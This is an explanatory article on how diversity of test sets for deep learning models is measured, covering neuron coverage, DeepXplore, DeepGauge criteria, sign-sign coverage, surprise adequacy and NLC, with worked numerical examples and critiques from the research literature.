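# Test-set diversity in deep learning evaluation, and the difficulty of measuring semantic diversity

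## Why test sets are expected to be diverse

Test-set diversity is the degree to which the inputs in a test set differ from one another. A test set (or test suite) is the collection of inputs engineers use to test software, here a deep learning model. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. In use, such a model will receive far more inputs than anyone can try beforehand, so testers want the few they try to differ in ways that matter. Since 2017, software engineering researchers have proposed various scores for diversity, and they calculate many of these from numbers inside the model. Researchers disagree about what the scores measure and whether a high score makes for a better test.

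### Networks, inputs and labels

A deep neural network consists of small computing units, the neurons, which sit in layers. In a simple network each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it by zero otherwise. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input:

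activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The first layer receives the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, the last layer gives the output, and the hidden layers lie between them. According to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the early hidden layers of an image network pick out edges and colours, and the late ones pick out things like noses, wheels and headlights. During training, an algorithm goes through many inputs, each with its correct answer (its label), and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. After training, the weights stay fixed. Testing means running the network on labelled inputs and comparing its outputs with the labels. The share of correct outputs is the accuracy, and a single wrong output is a misprediction.

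Nobody can test a model on every possible input. One driving dataset that recurs in this literature pairs each video frame with the steering wheel angle at that moment. A frame has 480 by 640 pixels with three colour values each, or 921,600 values in total. Each value has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames has more than two million digits. Nearly all of these frames are noise, but the ones that show a road are still far too many to list.

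Labels also cost money. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a purchased tumour classifier on its own patients. Scans are easy to collect, but labelling one may require a biopsy.

Neural networks also lack a specification. Engineers can write down what each part of a braking program should do, but for a network they have only examples and trained weights, and no document states how wet asphalt should affect the steering. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) point to this gap in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, and also to the size of the models. VGG-16, an image classifier that is small by current standards, has more than 100 million adjustable parameters. Some mispredictions are also normal in a statistical model, so one wrong output does not show that something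 needs repair, whereas in ordinary code it usually would.

### The same accuracy on two test sets

Suppose a network steers a car from a front camera, and a tester can pay for 100 labelled frames. She could take 100 near-identical frames from a few seconds of dry, empty motorway, or 100 frames that vary in weather, road and traffic. An output counts as correct if it is within two degrees of the human driver's steering angle. Suppose the network gets 95 frames right in each set.

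If she drew the varied frames independently and at random from all the driving the car will do, the variance of her estimate is the variance of a single outcome divided by the number of frames. Li and colleagues take this as the baseline for any cleverer method. Here the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 / 100, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the accuracy on the road probably lies between 91% and 99%.

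The formula does not hold for the near-identical frames, because whatever makes the steering right in one frame makes it right in the next, so their outcomes are correlated. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. With ρ = 0.9, the 100 motorway frames carry about as much information about driving in general as 1.1 independent frames. Her 95% therefore describes a few seconds on one motorway and is almost no evidence about driving in rain.

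If a tester chooses driving frames for variety, with snow as frequent as sunshine, a network's 95% accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy on the road, where snow is rare in most places. It shows that the network handled most of the tested conditions correctly. To estimate road accuracy, the tester would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs. Diverse and representative test sets serve different purposes, and most research on diversity scores is more concerned with finding errors than with estimating average accuracy.

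### What software testers assume

The case for diverse tests is older than deep learning. Testers of ordinary programs measure code coverage, the share of the code that runs at least once during testing. Statement coverage counts individual instructions, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is closer than ten metres and holds its speed otherwise. Tests at 50, 60 and 70 metres all run the same branch, so finding an error in the braking branch requires a test at a shorter distance, such as five metres. Random testing may never produce the input needed to expose an error. Pei and colleagues describe a program whose faulty branch runs only for one particular 32-bit value, which a random draw hits about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Safety standards therefore include coverage criteria. The automotive standard ISO 26262 specifies statement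 coverage even for the least critical components, and a much stricter criterion for the most critical ones.

Why should running more of the code find more errors? Li and colleagues trace the belief to two assumptions. The homogeneity assumption is that inputs which exercise the same part of a program either all fail or all pass, so that a tester can skip duplicates. The diversity assumption is that a suite with high coverage reaches the corners where rare errors hide. They then restate both in the language of sampling. Let H be 1 when the output is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and let Z be the part of the program that an input exercises. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about H in two:

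Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The term E[Var(H | Z)] measures how much H varies, on average, among inputs that exercise the same part. If every part is perfectly homogeneous, this term is zero, and one test per part is enough to determine H for every input. Var(E[H | Z]) measures how much the mean of H differs between parts, and a tester accounts for it by testing every part. But if H varies a lot within parts, the tester learns little from one test per part.

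Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, apply the argument to neural networks. They reason that tests from different regions of the input space should put the software into more distinct internal states than the same number of tests from one region, and so should find more distinct defects. These regions are hard to define for a network because it has no branches in the programmer's sense, since every input passes through the same multiplications. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code but brought fewer than 10% of the neurons above the chosen threshold. They therefore proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that exceed such a threshold for at least one test input.

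Neuron coverage gives testers parts of a network to cover, but inputs that exercise the same neurons may not pass or fail together. The main reason for doubt is adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose to make the model err. Natural inputs come from real data without such changes. Pei and colleagues found a road image for which a driving network correctly steered left. When they darkened the image slightly, the same network steered right, into the guardrail. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) report from a preliminary exploration that adversarial examples lie throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) similarly reports that natural and adversarial inputs raised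 five coverage scores about equally when the sets were the same size, and attributes this to both kinds of input lying in the same regions.

The homogeneity assumption may still hold in a weaker form. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) notes that most adversarial inputs are unrealistic and bear more on a model's robustness to tampering than on its everyday accuracy. Two successive natural frames of a dry motorway will usually pass or fail together, as the calculation with ρ = 0.9 assumed. But the adversarial cases show that similar inputs are not guaranteed to do so, and one correct result on a foggy frame does not establish that the model handles fog in general.

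Aghababaeyan and colleagues question the diversity assumption, arguing that a more varied set of inputs does not necessarily raise a network's coverage and that covering neurons does not fully exercise the logic implicit in the weights. Natural samples are also very sparse in the space that the coverage criteria divide into cells, according to the same short paper that found adversarial examples everywhere in it. A program that generates tests to fill the empty cells may therefore produce strange images without adding any new driving conditions.

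*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes that short paper's case against coverage. It bases its reply on a count of the combinations of values that occur in natural data, which it treats as coverage of the network's input layer. This defends covering the inputs but leaves the argument about hidden neurons largely unanswered.

### An earlier score for whole suites

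If a network has no trustworthy parts to cover, a tester can try to score the spread of the suite directly. Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Test Set Diameter*, had done this for ordinary software two years before neuron coverage appeared. Their idea is to let a file compressor judge similarity. A compressor shortens data by exploiting repetition, so a set of similar inputs shrinks a great deal when compressed together, and a set of unrelated inputs hardly shrinks beyond what each would do alone. Write C(X) for the compressed length of the whole set X. The core of the score is

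NCD₁(X) = (C(X) − the smallest C(x) of any member x) / (the largest C of X with one member left out)

If four inputs each compress to 1,000 bytes and are copies of one another, an ideal compressor stores the set in about 1,000 bytes, and the score is (1,000 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0. If they have nothing in common, the set takes 4,000 bytes, and the score is (4,000 − 1,000) / 3,000 = 1. The full definition takes the largest such value over the set and all its subsets. That is too slow to compute, so the procedure removes one input at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the set with the largest compressed size.

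On three Java libraries, suites chosen by diameter needed an average of 3 to 9 inputs to reach 95% of the best attainable code coverage, while random suites needed 13 to 43. But Feldt and colleagues noticed that the procedure chose the longest inputs first, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 between length and order of selection. Long inputs have more room to differ, and they also exercise more code. When input length was held between 90 and 110 bytes, the advantage shrank, but the selected suites were still 49% to 70% smaller than random ones at the same coverage. The evidence for actual errors is weaker because it comes from one program of 538 lines with errors planted by people, where the selected suites were 45% smaller at 95% of the attainable fault detection.

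The score needs no access to the program and works on any kind of data, which appeals to testers who must choose tests before the software exists. But its running time grows with the square of the number of candidates (40 to 60 minutes for 1,000 short inputs on a laptop of the time), and testers cannot easily explain why two inputs count as different. A more serious concern for camera frames is that a general-purpose compressor works on bytes and cannot compress random sensor noise, so two frames of the same empty motorway could count as quite different.

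### Five things called diversity

The principle behind the network criteria is that, for effective testing, "the test set should be characterised by high diversity", as Gerasimou and colleagues put it, so that it exercises different behaviours of the system. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), describes the same assumption in methods that generate tests, where exploring more of a model's behaviour is expected to improve the chance of finding errors. "Behaviour" here has to include how the network reaches its output as well as the output itself. The network might hold the car straight on the dry motorway because of the lane markings, but in snow because of the tail lights ahead, reaching the same steering angle by a different route. Behavioural diversity is the number of such routes that a test set brings out. The principle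 requires it to be high, but nobody can measure it directly. Researchers instead measure substitutes that they hope increase with it, and several of these are also called "diversity".

Raw-input diversity is how much the files themselves differ. Camera noise alters many of the pixels between two successive motorway frames, so comparing pixels shows a difference that a driver would not notice. Semantic diversity is how much the inputs differ in content that matters to the task, such as rain, a roundabout or a cyclist. The varied frames have a lot of it and the near-identical frames have almost none, but a tester needs human descriptions or another model to measure it.

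Activation diversity is how much the activations inside the tested network vary across the test set. It may vary with meaning, since late layers pick out objects, but it may also vary with brightness or some texture that no human would think of as a driving condition. The literature already mixes activation diversity with semantic diversity. Gerasimou and colleagues, for example, use "semantic diversity" to describe a score they compute from the activations of the neurons that contribute most to the decision.

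Output diversity is how much a model's outputs vary across a test set. One hundred frames of straight road in every kind of weather should all yield a steering angle near zero, so a test set can be semantically diverse but have little output diversity. Frames from a long bend on a single dry road are semantically similar but yield varied angles. For classifiers, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses an evenness index from ecology, which is highest when predictions are spread equally over the classes and zero when they all fall in one class.

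Diversity of faults is the number of separate causes behind the mispredictions. If one flash of low sun caused all five errors in the motorway frames, those errors count as one fault, while the five errors in the varied frames might have five causes and need five repairs. Testers care most about this kind of diversity, but they cannot know it in advance, because they need labels to find the mispredictions and a further method, usually grouping similar ones, to estimate the number of causes. The other measures of diversity are useful if they predict diversity of faults.

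Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. Pei and colleagues and Ma and colleagues treat neuron activations as a usable proxy for what a test set exercises. Gerasimou and colleagues object that a neuron can be highly active without contributing to the decision, and that only neurons that do contribute should count. Aghababaeyan and colleagues prefer to measure diversity from the inputs, partly because testers often can't access the internals of a proprietary model. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that test generation should not aim for higher neuron coverage. They do not call coverage useless, and a tester could accept their conclusion and still look for a better way to use activations.

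## Counting activated neurons as a measure of diversity

A programmer writes the branches of a braking program, so a tester can list them. A driving network learns its rules in training, and Pei and colleagues locate those rules in the neurons. A neuron computes its output from the activations of the layer before it, just as a statement in ordinary software uses the results of earlier statements. The next layer multiplies that output by a weight, so a neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing. A test set that never activates the neuron therefore never uses whatever the neuron learned, much as a test set with only distant obstacles never runs the braking branch.

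The argument also depends on different neurons holding different rules. Pei and colleagues cite earlier studies of image networks in which each neuron tended to detect its own feature independently of the others. If that is right, the number of neurons a test set activates is a fair estimate of how many rules it exercises.

Pei and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Suppose the network classifies anything with a red nose as a car. Ordinary tests would rarely reveal this error, because few pictures show a red nose. The error occurs only when both neurons are active on the same picture, but the score they propose counts neurons one at a time. A test set with a red car and a pale face would activate both neurons and get full credit, even if none of its pictures showed a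 red nose.

### The formula

Let N be the set of neurons, T the test set, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n for input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage (NC) is then

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Pei and colleagues write this formula with the symbol for "for all x in T", and Harel-Canada and colleagues copy it. The intended meaning is "for at least one". Pei and colleagues use those words when they describe their experiments, and *RobOT* (2021), a paper on testing networks for robustness, defines a covered neuron the same way.

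Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example of neuron coverage (NC) in a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. For a single input, four of the six neurons have activations above 0, so NC at threshold 0 is 4/6, or 0.67. Only one has an activation above 0.75, so NC at that threshold is 1/6, or 0.17.

Suppose the first input activates neurons 1 to 4, with only neuron 1 above 0.75, and a second input activates neurons 3, 4 and 5, with only neuron 5 above 0.75. Together they activate five of the six neurons, so NC at threshold 0 rises from 0.67 to 0.83. At threshold 0.75 it rises from 1/6 to 2/6. Under the "for all" reading, only neurons 3 and 4 would count at threshold 0, so adding the second input would lower the score from 0.67 to 0.33. Under the correct reading, an extra input can never lower the score, and a copy of an earlier input leaves it unchanged.

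Layers can differ a lot in the size of their outputs, so for such networks Pei and colleagues rescale the activations before they apply the threshold. For each input they take the smallest and largest activation in a layer and compute

scaled activation = (activation − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

The most active neuron in the layer then has the value 1 and the least active has 0, whatever the input.

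### Generating tests with DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues built NC into a program, DeepXplore, that makes new tests by altering existing inputs. It needs no labels, because it runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It starts from a seed, an input that all the networks put in the same class c, and picks one network j at random. At each step it also picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and changes the input a little in the direction that most increases

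Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the sum runs over all networks except j, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term grows as the other networks give class c a higher probability, the second as network j gives it a lower one, and the third as neuron n becomes more active. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. When the networks predict different classes, the program keeps the input, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as brightening the whole image or placing small black rectangles on it to imitate dirt on the lens.

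From 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of 15 networks. Its inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, as expected, since the program searches for uncovered neurons.

Pei and colleagues support NC with three experiments. They compare it with code coverage, test whether it makes the generated inputs more diverse, and count the neurons that two inputs both activate, for pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes. In the comparison, ten random inputs ran all the code of every network, but their NC at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% for a large photograph classifier to 33.1% for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. High NC is therefore harder to reach than high code coverage, but this doesn't show that the inputs that raise NC are the ones a tester needs.

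To test the effect on diversity, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits three times with the neuron term off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1). They measured the distance between each generated image and its seed as the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. With the neuron term on, NC rose by just over one percentage point in each run and the average distance rose by between 7% and 30%, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues regard this fall as acceptable because tiny changes to one image can produce many disagreements with the same root cause. They conclude that a small gain in NC brings a large gain in diversity.

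That conclusion rests on measuring diversity as each image's distance from its own seed, but images could all lie far from their seeds and still resemble one another. DeepXplore could only brighten or darken whole images in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly meant a larger change in brightness. This is raw-input diversity, as defined earlier, and nobody counted the causes behind the disagreements.

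When Pei and colleagues trained three digit-recognition networks further with 100 DeepXplore images added to their training data, average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with random or adversarial images. They did not repeat this with DeepXplore images made without the neuron term, so the gain may come entirely from the disagreements between networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues, among others, later ran tests and disputed the broader claim that raising NC makes a better test set.

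### The threshold, and full scores from a few inputs

NC depends heavily on the threshold, and no theory determines what the threshold should be. Harel-Canada and colleagues call the choice an open issue in the early research and report NC at four thresholds. Averaged over eight networks, the NC of their unaltered test images was 85.6% at threshold 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. The threshold also affects how the networks rank. DenseNet121, an image classifier with 121 layers, had the highest NC of the eight at threshold 0 and the lowest at 0.5 and 0.75.

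The same can happen to two test sets on one network. Suppose the highest activation set A produces is 0.9 in one of six neurons and 0.3 in the other five, while set B produces 0.8 in three neurons and 0 in the others. At a threshold of 0.2, A scores 6/6 and B scores 3/6, but at 0.5, A scores 1/6 and B still scores 3/6. Which set scores as more diverse therefore depends on the threshold the tester picks.

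Ma and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to using a single threshold for all neurons, even though some have outputs with a low average and very little variation while others vary widely. If the threshold is slightly too high, no realistic input may activate the first kind. The rescaling causes a second problem because it uses the layer's minimum and maximum outputs for each input separately. A layer with outputs 1, 2 and 3 for one image and 10, 20 and 30 for another gets the scaled values 0, 0.5 and 1 both times, so NC doesn't reflect the tenfold difference in outputs.

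Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, object that NC is too easy to satisfy. They state that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100%, though they don't say how many. Pei and colleagues reported lower coverage, largely because they used a stricter threshold. All 10,000 images of a standard digit test set reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks when a neuron counted only if its scaled activation was above 0.75. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as soon as the sum inside it is not negative. Even at 0.75, coverage can reach 100%, as it did when Pei and colleagues ran the full test set of a detector for malicious PDF files.

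DeepXplore's own results strengthen the objection. DeepXplore brought all 15 networks to 100% NC in a few minutes at most, starting from 6 to 35 seeds, although for the image networks Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. If the tester who can pay for 100 labelled driving frames reaches 100% NC with the first ten, the score can't help her choose the other 90.

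### Dividing up each neuron's range

Ma and colleagues responded with DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria. They drop the common threshold and run the training data through the network to record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs. Values between these two form the neuron's major function region, and values outside them form its corner-case region. Ma and colleagues expect errors in both regions.

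Take a neuron whose outputs on the training data ran from 0 to 10. For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the tester cuts this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the test set reaches. With k = 5 the sections are two units wide. Test inputs that produce 1, 1.5 and 7 reach the first and the fourth, so the neuron scores 2/5. The score for the network adds up the covered sections of all neurons:

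KMNC(T, k) = (covered sections, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

A value of 12 falls in none of the sections, and two other criteria cover such values. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) gives every neuron two corners, one below its range and one above it, and measures the share of all corners that the test set reaches. If the network has two neurons and 12 is the only value outside its neuron's range, NBC is 1/4. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper corners, so here it is 1/2. Ma and colleagues measure the upper corners separately because studies of what networks learn suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful patterns.

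Many neurons can never reach the lower corner. The function max(0, …) never gives a negative output, so if a neuron's lowest training value was 0, no input can bring its output below that, and a network with such neurons cannot reach 100% NBC. Ma and colleagues think this may be why SNAC was higher than NBC in most of their tests.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) compares neurons within a layer and needs no range at all. It is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. Suppose a layer of four neurons gives these outputs for three images:

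| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Image B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Image C | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

With k = 1, neuron 1 is the most active for two images and neuron 3 for the other, so TKNC is 2/4. With k = 2, every neuron is in the top two for at least one image, so TKNC is 4/4. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. In this single layer, the three images give two patterns for k = 1 and three for k = 2.

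KMNC makes a full score harder to reach, partly because it sets more targets than there are tests. Each input can reach only one section per neuron, so 100 frames can cover at most 10% of a neuron's 1,000 sections. The pattern count has even more possible targets. On two large photograph classifiers, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 different patterns. When nearly every image has its own pattern, the count mostly reflects the size of the test set.

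### What adversarial examples did to the scores

To see whether the criteria detect errors, Ma and colleagues made adversarial examples with four known attack methods and added them to the ordinary test images. They used three small digit classifiers and the two photograph classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that Ma and colleagues offered no method for generating tests to meet the criteria. Others later wrote programs that do this, and *RobOT* lists two of them, DeepHunter and ADAPT.

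Most scores rose when images from an attack were added. On the digit network LeNet-4, one attack raised KMNC (with 10,000 sections) from 39.7% to 52.3%, NBC from 9.1% to 16.2% and SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7%. TKNC (k = 1) rose less, from 62.2% to 66.2%. On ResNet-50, another attack raised NBC from 4.1% to 11.5%. NC hardly changed at any of four thresholds. Ma and colleagues infer that their criteria reflect a difference between correct and incorrect behaviour that NC does not, and that raising coverage on these criteria could to some extent help to find defects. They add that, as in ordinary software, higher coverage does not guarantee that a test set will reveal new defects.

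However, the set with adversarial examples was twice as large as the original, and adding inputs can never lower any of these scores. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly over its 10,000 sections, 10,000 random images would reach about 63% of the sections and 20,000 would reach about 86%, even if none of the images were unusual. KMNC on LeNet-4 rose by less than that, so the larger number of images may explain the whole increase.

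The larger number of images can't by itself explain the rise in NBC on ResNet-50. A second batch of natural images will on average reach no more new corners than the first did, so doubling the set with natural images should at most have doubled NBC, from 4.1% to 8.2%. Adding the adversarial images raised it to 11.5%, so that attack did push neurons to values that natural images rarely produce. This result fits poorly with the 2020 comparison of equal-sized sets mentioned earlier, in which natural and adversarial inputs raised five coverage scores about equally. The effect probably depends on the attack and the network.

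The attacks differed a great deal in their effect on coverage. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues describe as arguably the most effective for the least change to the image, raised NBC on VGG-19 only from 2.8% to 2.9% and left SNAC on LeNet-4 unchanged. They suggest that its smaller changes disturb the network less. If so, the boundary criteria respond to how strongly an attack disturbs the neurons, and they miss small disturbances that still change the network's answer.

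It is also unclear whether a measure of diversity should rise here. A picture of a 7 with a few altered pixels is still a picture of a 7. A tester looking for every kind of misbehaviour will count it as new, but it adds no semantic diversity, so NC's failure to rise is not a defect for a tester who wants to measure that.

### Pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues answered their own objection differently, with criteria for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. They adapted a rule from aviation guidance for the most critical software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In their version, called sign-sign coverage, a neuron is on if the sum inside it is at least zero and off otherwise. Two test inputs cover a pair if the first neuron switches between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron, in the next layer, also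 switches.

Full sign-sign coverage implies full NC at threshold 0, because a neuron that switches between two inputs is on for one of them. The reverse does not hold. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons contain 10,000 pairs, which a few training images will not cover. Sign-sign coverage is also closer to the clown example than NC is, because it concerns how one neuron's output affects another.

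The rule does not fully isolate that effect, as the paper's worked example shows. A first-layer neuron drops from 0.4 to zero, its two neighbours keep their sign, and a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to off, so the pair counts as covered. But one neighbour rises from 0 to 2, which the definition treats as no change, and its weight of −7 pushes the next-layer neuron's sum down to −14. If that neighbour had stayed at zero, the sum would have been exactly zero and the next-layer neuron would have counted as still on. The neighbour therefore caused the switch that the rule attributes to the first neuron.

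In the later version of the paper, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues used an optimisation method to generate tests for small digit networks. On four of these networks, the tests covered between 98.4% and 99.7% of the pairs, and between 7.1% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. Reaching such high coverage required tests built for the purpose. They also report that a few of their generated inputs, none adversarial, were enough for high NC.

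### Activations follow the class

Another objection is that a neuron's activation depends strongly on the class of the input. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, ran 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 for each digit, through three small networks and plotted the output of every neuron. The plots showed a band for each digit, because images of the same digit produced very similar outputs in the same neurons. Pu and colleagues conclude that different classes have different levels of NC, and that it is unreasonable to raise NC blindly. They calculate NC for one image at a time, whereas the formula is for a set, but the NC of a set also depends on the classes of its images. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise found that some classes have higher NC by default, and that raising NC steered the altered images towards those classes.

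Pei and colleagues measured the same dependence in 2017 and took it as evidence in favour of NC. In a digit network with 268 neurons, one image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 of these on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. A second image of the same digit therefore added about 10 new neurons, for a combined NC of about 35%, while an image of a different digit added about 38, for a combined NC of about 45%.

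A test set with all ten digits is more diverse than a set with one, and a good measure should reflect that. But a tester with labels can count the digits herself. She would want the score to separate ten similar 7s from ten 7s in different handwriting. That difference has to show up in the 10 or so neurons that a second image of the same digit adds, while a change in the mix of classes moves the score much more. If she compares two sets with different mixes, she can't tell whether the scores differ because of the classes or because of variety within them. She can avoid this by comparing only sets with the same mix, but she doesn't know the mix for unlabelled data, and steering angles have no classes to balance.

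The finer criteria have the same problem, since they start from the same activations. If images of 7s drive a neuron to between 6 and 8 and images of 1s leave it near zero, adding 1s to a set of 7s covers new sections for KMNC and may change which neurons rank as most active for TKNC. All of these criteria also record only whether some input reached a target. Once one input has reached a section, another hundred in that section add nothing to the score, so the score is a poor measure of how the set is spread over the range. Two later scores, surprise coverage and NLC, instead use the distances between activations or their variances and covariances.

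## Measuring the spread and novelty of activations

Neuron boundary coverage counts an image that drives a neuron to 12 the same as one that drives it to 50 if, as in the earlier example, the neuron's outputs on the training data ran from 0 to 10, because both values lie above that range. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that this ignores how far an activation falls outside the range. They also argue that testers should measure diversity relative to the training data, since a network is more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs.

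An activation trace is the list of activations that a chosen group of neurons produces for one input. A layer of three neurons might give the trace (0.2, 0, 3.1) for one driving frame. Each trace is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the traces of the training inputs form a cloud of points. Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a new input's trace is compared with that cloud. Kim, Feldt and Yoo define two versions of it.

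### Surprise as rarity and as distance

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how rare a trace is. The method places a bell-shaped bump K on every training trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new trace, which gives an estimated density. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that density:

density(x) = (1 / |T|) × Σ K(trace(x) − trace(t)), summed over all training inputs t in T

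LSA(x) = −log density(x)

A trace in a crowded region has a high density and a low LSA. With natural logarithms, LSA rises by about 2.3 each time the density falls by a factor of ten. For classifiers, Kim, Feldt and Yoo compare a new input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, because an image can look ordinary among all digits but unusual for a 7. They also restrict the calculation to one layer, since the density estimate fails numerically when it includes all neurons.

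Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works only for classifiers. The method finds the training trace t₁ that is closest to the new trace and has the same predicted class. It then finds the trace t₂ that is closest to t₁ and has a different predicted class. DSA is the ratio of the two distances:

DSA(x) = distance(x, t₁) / distance(t₁, t₂)

Suppose a digit network has a layer of two neurons. Two training images that it classifies as 7s have traces at (5, 5) and (3, 8), and the nearest training image of any other class, a 1, is at (1, 2). The network classifies a new image with the trace (5, 2) as a 7. The closest training 7, at (5, 5), is 3 away from the new image and 5 away from the 1, so DSA is 3/5, or 0.6. A new 7 at (5, 6) has a DSA of 0.2, and one at (13, 11) has a DSA of 2.0.

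Kim, Feldt and Yoo expect DSA to pick out inputs near the border between two classes, but the ratio doesn't depend on direction. A new 7 at (8, 5) is also 3 away from (5, 5), so it has the same DSA of 0.6 as the image at (5, 2), even though one of these images has moved towards the 1 and the other away from it.

Steering angles have no classes, so a tester with driving frames can use only LSA.

### Surprise coverage

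Both scores apply to single inputs. To score a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound U, divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and count the buckets that the set reaches:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain the score of at least one test input) / n

With U = 2 and ten buckets, the images with DSA values of 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0 fall into the first, third and tenth buckets, so surprise coverage is 3/10. Adding the image at (8, 5) leaves it at 3/10, because that image shares a bucket with the one at (5, 2), even though their traces are 4.2 apart. Similarly, a snowy frame and a frame from a tunnel may be equally unfamiliar to a driving network, in which case adding the second doesn't increase coverage. Surprise coverage therefore measures how much the novelty of test inputs varies, but it is a poor measure of how much the inputs differ from one another.

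The bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being useful, as when a classifier of animal photographs is shown a traffic sign. The tester has to choose the bound. For LSA, Kim, Feldt and Yoo set it by hand at 2,000 for a digit network, 100 for a network that classifies small photographs, and 150 and 5 for two driving networks. They used 1,000 buckets each time, so 100 frames can cover at most 10% of them, as with KMNC's 1,000 sections.

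Their results for one driving network show that the score depends on more than the number of inputs. The network's 5,614 ordinary test frames covered 30% of the LSA buckets, or 300. Adding 1,400 frames with black rectangles raised coverage to 42%, and then adding 700 frames with altered lighting raised it to 76%. Those last 700 frames covered 340 new buckets, more than all the ordinary frames together. Much of this rise reflects how unusual the images were for the network, because making a road scene lighter or darker adds little semantic diversity.

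Novelty is useful to a tester if it points to errors. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that networks were less accurate on digits and small photographs with higher surprise. They also trained networks further on sets of 100 altered images, drawn from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lower half, the lowest three quarters or the whole range. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. This modestly supports varying the degree of surprise when training on altered images, which is a different task from testing.

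The scores also depend on the layer used and on randomness in training, neither of which is a property of the test set. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used LSA to tell adversarial digits from ordinary ones and measured how often an adversarial image scores higher than an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the result was 99.6% with one layer and 38% with the last hidden layer, where adversarial images tended to score lower. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found that the scores can also be highly sensitive to randomness in training, so retraining the same network on the same data may change the scores for the same images.

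DSA is also slow, because it compares each test input with every training input. A later variant replaces these comparisons with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the training traces. *MetaSel* (2025) uses this variant alongside the two originals to select tests. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) includes both originals, but not NLC, in a tool that runs many test scores through one interface.

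### NLC and the covariance matrix

NeuraL Coverage (NLC) measures the spread of activations within the test set, so it needs no comparison with training traces. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) propose it in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* because neurons in a layer work together, and they regard the layer as the smallest unit worth measuring. A criterion that looks at each neuron separately can't detect, for example, that two neurons' activations rise together.

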